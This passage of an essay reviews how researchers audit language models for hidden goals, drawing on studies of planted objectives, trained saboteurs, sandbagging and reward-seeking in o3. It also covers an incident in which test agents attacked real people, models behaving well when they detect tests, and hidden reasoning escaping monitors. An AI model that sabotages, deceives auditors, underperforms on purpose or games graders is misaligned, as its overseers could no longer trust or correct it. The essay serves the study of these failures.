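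In a last exchange, one commenter argued that Ngo had the order backwards, because engineers built steam engines more than a century before physicists had thermodynamics, and the engines gave the physicists something to measure. Another replied that James Watt's much better engine depended on research by his friend Joseph Black, who had measured how much heat it takes to turn water into steam. Black had one well-chosen concept and a way to measure it on real steam, though he lacked a complete theory of heat. No one in these exchanges offered both a concept and a way to measure it for a trained network.

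## 2020–2026: judging trained models and alignment proposals without the theory

AI companies trained increasingly capable language models, which learn to write text and computer code, even though they had no theory of good reasoning. Before each release, they had to decide whether to trust the model. Safety researchers had to choose which proposals to work on. Both groups developed methods for making these judgements, and several studies have since measured how well the methods work.

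### Finding a planted goal

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They deliberately gave a language model a bad goal and asked four teams who didn't know the goal to investigate the model.

Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as people would. Reward models make mistakes, such as giving a recipe extra credit for containing chocolate. Marks and colleagues trained their model on documents describing a list of such mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. It began to exploit others on the list, although training had never rewarded it for that. It had apparently learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models rate highly.

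Three of the four teams discovered this aim. They studied the model's behaviour, searched its training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often recognise as topics or ideas. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

The model was a learned system with the wrong goal, and three teams found that goal without a theory of good reasoning. This counts heavily against the claim that developers need such a theory to find wrong goals. But the teams were looking for a flaw, and the training data contained documents about the mistakes the model was exploiting. If a goal arose by accident, the training data might contain no such documents.

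Anthropic later tested its own release checks in a similar way. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and included two harmless versions for comparison. An AI agent tested all five. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results and decide which models were saboteurs.

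Bowman classified all five models correctly, which coin tosses would do one time in 32. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models. The AI agent on its own would have caught only one saboteur. It usually detected sabotage within a single conversation, but averaging its scores over thousands of conversations hid that evidence. Bowman caught the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

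Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained these models to hide what they were doing, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Rare misbehaviour would also be hard to catch this way. If a model misbehaves in one test conversation in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 2,100 conversations is

1 − 0.999^2,100 ≈ 88%

If a model misbehaves in one conversation in a million, a test of 2,000 conversations has about a 0.2% chance of catching it. If the model can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, running more conversations won't help.

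### Models trained not to confess

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and made them harder to audit by training them all to deny the behaviour when asked. One model gave only glowing feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Another quietly argued against regulating AI.

An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this to just over 50%. They used another AI model to generate a wide variety of prompts, without examining the internals of the model being investigated.

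Tools that read a model's internal activity gave mixed results. One, which answers questions about that activity in words, raised the success rate from 0% to 88% for some of the models that opposed AI regulation, but its answers were sometimes too general or noisy to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent could miss the behaviour even when a tool could turn up good evidence, because the agent used the tool too little or failed to separate the important evidence from the rest.

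When auditing the models, the agent found behaviours instilled through documents much more easily than those instilled through example conversations. The success rates are therefore hard to apply to a real release, because developers looking for an accidental goal don't know which kind of planted goal it resembles.

Developers have a related problem with models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Jordan Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify which ones. Neither studying the models' behaviour nor using simple methods to read their internal activity reliably distinguished deliberate underperformers from models that were just less able.

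### Two motives for the same behaviour

In all these studies, someone had planted the fault. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, looked for one that had arisen in ordinary training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning.

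During this training, an automated grader scores what the model does. One model might learn to do what its developers want, and another to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two behave identically, so they get the same scores. The 2017 argument is about this kind of situation, in which developers can't tell from good results what a system is aiming at.

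Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what the model believed about the grader. They took two copies of the same version of o3 and trained each on a different set of invented documents. According to one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set had it the other way round. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. They broke the promise at these rates:

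| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of o3 was far more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. The researchers also tested harmless preferences in coding tasks, such as single or double quotation marks, and again found that o3 sided with the grader more as training went on. When they set users against OpenAI's leaders and left the grader out, the results changed comparatively little, so o3 was not just becoming more obedient to everyone.

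Telling the model what the grader wanted would have been a worse test, because the model might not have believed the claim or might have guessed that this was a test. When researchers stated such a conflict openly to GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, it treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user.

The theory programme had produced precise concepts but no way to measure them in a trained network. Højmark and colleagues had a way to measure reward-seeking, which they defined as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition relies on the everyday idea that an agent acts on its beliefs about what someone wants, and it doesn't require an account of how an ideal agent would reason.

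The method has limits as a basis for trusting a model. It only tests for motives that someone already suspects, because the documents have to set a particular motive against another. It also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, and the second kind has no reason to behave once the grader loses its power. The numbers are for versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't describe the model that OpenAI released.

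Still, the finding supports part of MIRI's case. Ordinary training pushed a model towards a goal its developers didn't intend, and they wouldn't have learned this from its scores. The finding also supports Dewey's prediction that some problems of this kind would show up early enough to study.

### Asking a model what it would do

Questioning a model is an easier way to judge it. This method worked poorly in a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents in a routine test of hacking ability took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters.

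The testers had also set up the tasks incorrectly, so the tasks seemed unsolvable. Cyber Daily, an Australian news site, reported that AISI hadn't thought it necessary to tell models with alignment training not to manipulate people. So experienced evaluators had misjudged how far they could trust a trained model.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, AISI researchers replayed the scenario with the model involved, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately about attacking, it often answered that this would be harmful.

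The model may not have believed the person was real, a problem Højmark and colleagues avoided by changing models' beliefs through training. Even if it didn't, developers still can't predict its actions from what it says is right. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays but also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement might come from models noticing the test.

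Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion in September from using other models. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, Yudkowsky (2026) compared the part of a model that talks to users to Friedrich-Werner von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941. Schulenburg seems to have sincerely wanted good relations with the Soviet Union, and he learned of the German invasion only hours before it began. Anyone who judged Germany's plans by talking to him would have been badly misled, although he wasn't lying.

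The comparison explains how a model could give honest answers that don't predict its actions. It doesn't establish that current models contain two such parts. That would require looking inside them. If Yudkowsky is right, though, Dewey's idea of training a system to reason in ways people approve of becomes harder to carry out, because people might be approving the ambassador's reasoning.

### Reading part of a network

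Soares had wanted developers to be able to look inside a system and see what it was aiming at. For years the most ambitious interpretability researchers hoped to reverse-engineer trained networks completely.

Two of the leading teams have now given this up as their main aim. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team at Google DeepMind would work on specific safety problems and check its methods on tasks with measurable results. One of his reasons was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model realises it is being tested. The researchers got better results by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction than with more complex methods.

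A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, so the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team was having much more success translating internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already based monitors for its deployed models on such tools, but the team said they weren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

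This partly supports the 2017 argument and partly weakens it. Developers can learn something useful about what a network is doing without explaining all of it, and without a theory of what to look for. In *AuditBench*, for example, a sparse autoencoder listed the features most active in one model as it answered 50 unrelated prompts. Several were about AI governance and regulation, which led the agent to the hidden behaviour.

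But a tool that translates a network's activity into text is usually a learned system itself, and its translation can be wrong. Researchers can check it on behaviours they planted, but not directly on the cases that matter most, where nobody knows the answer. A monitor too unreliable to be the main defence is also far from what Soares had in mind, even if it catches many problems that developers would otherwise miss.

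### A theory of training

Some researchers have turned to a theory of training rather than a theory of good reasoning. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues ask why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning. Their framework measures the pressures that training puts on each trait, and they tested it on several models and training methods.

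In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) independently arrived at the Price equation, which had come up in the debate over whether intelligence is like evolutionary fitness. They applied it to a model's possible answers instead of plants or animals. Answers that earn more reward become more likely during training, which corresponds to leaving more offspring.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question. Five are correct, and four of those five sound very confident. Of the five wrong answers, two sound confident. That makes six confident answers out of ten, or 60%. Now suppose training makes each correct answer three times as likely as each wrong one. The share of confident answers becomes

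(4 × 3 + 2 × 1) ÷ (5 × 3 + 5 × 1) = 14 ÷ 20 = 70%

Confidence spread because it happened to go along with being right, even though nobody rewarded it. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. In their experiments on language models, the equation's estimates closely matched how the traits changed in training.

Neither theory explains what good reasoning is. The equation applies equally well to careful reasoning, flattery and frequent use of semicolons. But both theories bear directly on whether selection would push a system's goals towards something reasonable, a question Taylor and Cotton-Barratt could argue about only from intuition in 2017.

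The framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as working out what the grader wants. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a simpler mathematical model, makes the same prediction. The reason is that variety gives narrow habits fewer chances to earn reward. If a model practises 10,000 times across ten kinds of task, a habit that suits only one kind gets about 1,000 chances. Across 1,000 kinds, it gets about ten, while guessing what the grader wants still gets 10,000.

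This is bad news for developers, who usually try to fix a system that learns the wrong lesson by training it on more varied examples. It is also the kind of help MIRI hoped to get from theory, because it lets developers anticipate a failure before they build the system.

But researchers have to name and measure a trait before they can use the equation to work out whether it will spread. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suspects that researchers don't yet have the right words for what goes on in language models, and that this holds back alignment science. He suggests describing models in terms of computations that influence their behavior and that training can strengthen or weaken. This is close to what MIRI called deconfusion, but Betley starts with how training produces models, while MIRI started with an ideal reasoner.

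### Eleven proposals and four criteria

The other half of the 2017 argument is about alignment proposals. In *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, compared plans for training an advanced system with known methods. He asked four things about each one:

- Outer alignment: if the system pursued exactly the objective that developers train it on, would that be good?
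- Inner alignment: would training actually produce a system that pursues that objective?
- Training competitiveness: could careful developers train the system without falling far behind their rivals?
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do what people want from advanced AI?

Microscope AI, one of the plans, illustrates the criteria. Developers would train a network only to predict data, then use interpretability to learn what it had discovered, and people would act on that knowledge themselves. Training a network to predict is a familiar task, and a network that never acts in the world has fewer ways to cause harm. But the plan doesn't provide an AI system that does the work itself, which many customers want. It also needs interpretability tools much better than any that existed in 2020 or that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have produced since.

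Another plan, debate, has two copies of a system argue about a question in front of a human judge. It could give people a useful assistant, but that depends on whether the truth is easier to defend than a clever falsehood, and whether training produces systems whose actual goal is to win the debate.

The criteria let readers see which assumption each plan depends on, and they make it harder to hide a weak point behind a strong one. Hubinger used them without a formal theory, but he relied on the distinction between outer and inner alignment, which he and four colleagues, including MIRI's Garrabrant, had set out the year before. Clearer concepts therefore helped people judge proposals, as MIRI said they would, but these were informal concepts about training.

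The criteria can't be added up into a score, because a plan that does well on three of them and fails on inner alignment could still be a disaster. Inner alignment is also the hardest to assess from a written plan, and most of the 11 plans rely on transparency tools or other ways to check the model during training. How good such a plan is therefore depends on how well developers can judge trained models.

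### Looking for a counterexample

Christiano describes how he judges proposals in *My Research Methodology* (2021). He imagines an algorithm for training an aligned system, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the algorithm produces a badly misaligned one. If he succeeds, he changes the algorithm and starts again. The story doesn't have to be likely, because he wants an algorithm that works even if networks turn out to learn in unfavourable ways.

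*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), which he wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, applies this method to a system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The network may contain information that the camera doesn't show, such as whether a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The owners want to get that information from the network.

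An obvious proposal is to train the system on questions people can already answer, and hope that it also answers the rest honestly. The counterexample is that the system might instead learn to report what a person watching the camera would believe, which gives the same answers as honesty in every training case. When the thief fools the camera with a picture, the system then says the diamond is safe, although it has gone.

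Christiano, Cotra and Xu examined a series of more complicated proposals in the same way and found a counterexample to each. None of this required a theory of good reasoning. The fault was that two different aims fit the same training. Højmark and colleagues later looked for this fault in o3, so researchers had used the method to identify a real danger several years before anyone measured something like it in an advanced model.

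Searching for counterexamples works well for rejecting proposals, but is less reliable for approving them because the people searching may not think of every fault. The method can also be too strict, because developers might do better with a plan that will probably work than with no plan at all. Christiano accepted this drawback. If nobody can find a counterexample despite years of trying, that is some reason for confidence. Cryptographers similarly trust a code that experts have repeatedly failed to break, although they can run an attack to see whether it works.

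### What agreement between experts shows

Experienced people judge most research proposals by reading them and deciding which look promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much these people agree and whether AI models can match their judgement.

In one study, a Claude model wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussions, the estimated agreement between researchers was 53%, compared with 50% by chance. It rose to 68% for judgements that the researchers had discussed and felt strongly about. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

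Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, for which the estimated agreement was 77%. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Almost all the models, including some that did extremely well on other tests, scored close enough to 50% that they might have been guessing. In November 2026, Sarah Wang ran the test on newer models. Two of them scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

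With only 92 pairs, each model's score could easily be off by about ten points, so differences between models are weak evidence that one is better than another. But newer models are clearly not approaching the researchers' level as fast as they have improved on tasks that a computer can check.

It's tempting to read 77% as the share of pairs that the researchers got right, but it isn't. Suppose each pair has a correct answer, and every researcher independently finds it with probability p. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

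chance of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The formula gives 77% agreement whether researchers are right about 87% of the time or about 13% of the time, because people who are reliably wrong agree with each other as often as people who are reliably right.

Researchers don't judge independently either. If they all learned from the same papers, they may share the same mistakes and agree even more. Wei Dai raised this worry in 2017 about Open Philanthropy's advisors, who had similar backgrounds. The discussions could have the same effect if one researcher persuaded another of something false.

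By the same formula, researchers who are right about 62% of the time would agree 53% of the time, so the low agreement doesn't prove that their first impressions were worthless. The discussions also caught plain misreadings, which probably made the judgements better as well as more alike.

Agreement shows that the researchers share some standard, which they would need to work as a field. To find out whether the standard is any good, somebody would have to carry out the proposals and see which ones helped. Even that would test only whether researchers can pick useful experiments, since a project that produces an interesting result may do nothing to align an AGI. A commenter on *TASTE* also doubted that the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion, so the study may have measured quick judgements more than what experts can do at their best.

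When a failure is easy to measure, researchers don't have to rely on opinion. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery, in small models, and that the best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Soares had said in 2017 that alignment researchers lacked metrics, but they now have some for these failures. Anthropic warned, however, that its measurements are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that it hadn't tested whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training. A proposal can therefore beat its rivals on every available measure and still fail to prevent misbehaviour in real use.

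### Whether people can go on checking

This record could be evidence that developers can judge trained systems well enough without the theory and are getting better at it, or that they can do so only while the systems are too weak to fool them. Demski argued in late 2024 that the industry was moving away from the kind of system that people can check.

In *o1 is a bad idea*, Demski (2024) compared two OpenAI models: the earlier GPT-4 and the newly released o1, a predecessor of o3 that learned through reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before it answered. He argued that when GPT-4 reasons step by step, the words are more or less how it reaches its answer, because it learned to use language mainly by imitating people. OpenAI rewarded o1 for any pattern of words that led to better answers. Some of those patterns might help for reasons unrelated to what the words mean, and o1 could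 in principle develop a private language.

He thought GPT-4 had a valuable property, which he called "doing basically what it looks like it is doing". If someone asks it for help with their taxes, it basically tries to help. Its grasp of human concepts also seemed good enough for a lot of useful work. For example, it doesn't suggest turning the solar system into paperclips when someone asks for a plan to make paperclips.

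Demski contrasted this with MIRI's programme, which he described as trying to formalise human values because only formal systems can come with guarantees. A commenter objected that MIRI mainly wanted to learn how to make an AI system do one modest task without side effects, and Demski agreed that his description was "a caricature". He also said that progress in language models had moved him towards Christiano's side in some of his debates with Yudkowsky, and that he would have expected it to be harder to build a system that both understands people's requests and acts on them as well as GPT-4 does. Demski had spent years on agent foundations, so this is a significant concession, though he limited it to systems about as capable as GPT-4.

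Another commenter replied that good answers don't reveal GPT-4's internal goal, which might be to satisfy people until it sees a certain code word. Demski answered that the distinction between behavior and internal goal doesn't matter much at GPT-4's level, because the model isn't coherent enough to pursue a hidden goal cleverly. He expected it to matter more as systems improved, which would mean developers can't ignore a system's real aims indefinitely.

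Some commenters were more hopeful about o1. One thought that models that reason aloud could be safer than the alternatives, provided their written reasoning is faithful to how they reach their answers. One reply said that faithful reasoning would let developers notice when their alignment methods had failed and try again, though it wouldn't give a model good values. A more pessimistic reply predicted that companies would move on to systems whose reasoning nobody could read, because those would be more capable.

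Commenters also suggested rewarding the model for reasoning that people can understand. Demski didn't think this would be enough, because a readable sentence can still carry a pattern that only the model uses. He preferred having another program paraphrase each step, so that the model could rely only on the meaning. This works only if the paraphraser varies the wording enough to destroy any hidden pattern and the model can't manipulate the paraphraser.

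The work on o3 gives a partial answer. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found written reasoning about the grader in 30–32% of the transcripts, and actions aimed at pleasing the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of the transcripts, o3 acted to please the grader without writing about the grader. Its reasoning hadn't turned into a private language, and developers could learn a lot from reading it, but they would have missed a substantial part of the behaviour by relying on it alone.

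For the models that people have tested, the optimistic reading has the better evidence, and "developers can't tell" is too strong a claim. Auditors identified bad goals, a careful experiment distinguished two motives that had looked identical, and partly interpreting a network led investigators to faults they would otherwise have missed.

The evidence favours the view that the methods won't work on much more capable systems. Auditors did worst with models that researchers had trained to hide something, and more capable models will presumably be better at hiding things. Newer models' outputs also refer more often to being tested. Apollo Research wrote in *Apollo Update May 2026* that evaluations can't show what the next generation of models will do, and for that reason it made the study of how training shapes future systems its priority.

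The auditors will improve too, especially as they use more capable AI. The important question is whether they will improve faster than the models they audit, and nobody has measured this well. Researchers could start by planting the same hidden behaviours in each new generation of models and having the best available auditors look for them. A steady or rising success rate would be good evidence for the optimists. A falling rate would suggest that Demski was right about GPT-4 and that developers had limited time to find something better.

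Even then, developers wouldn't necessarily need MIRI's theory. To learn whether a model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested, a developer has to find out what that model computed, and a theory of how an ideal agent reasons doesn't contain this information. The theory might help the developer decide what to look for, but so far the most helpful ideas for that have come from studying how training works and how it goes wrong.
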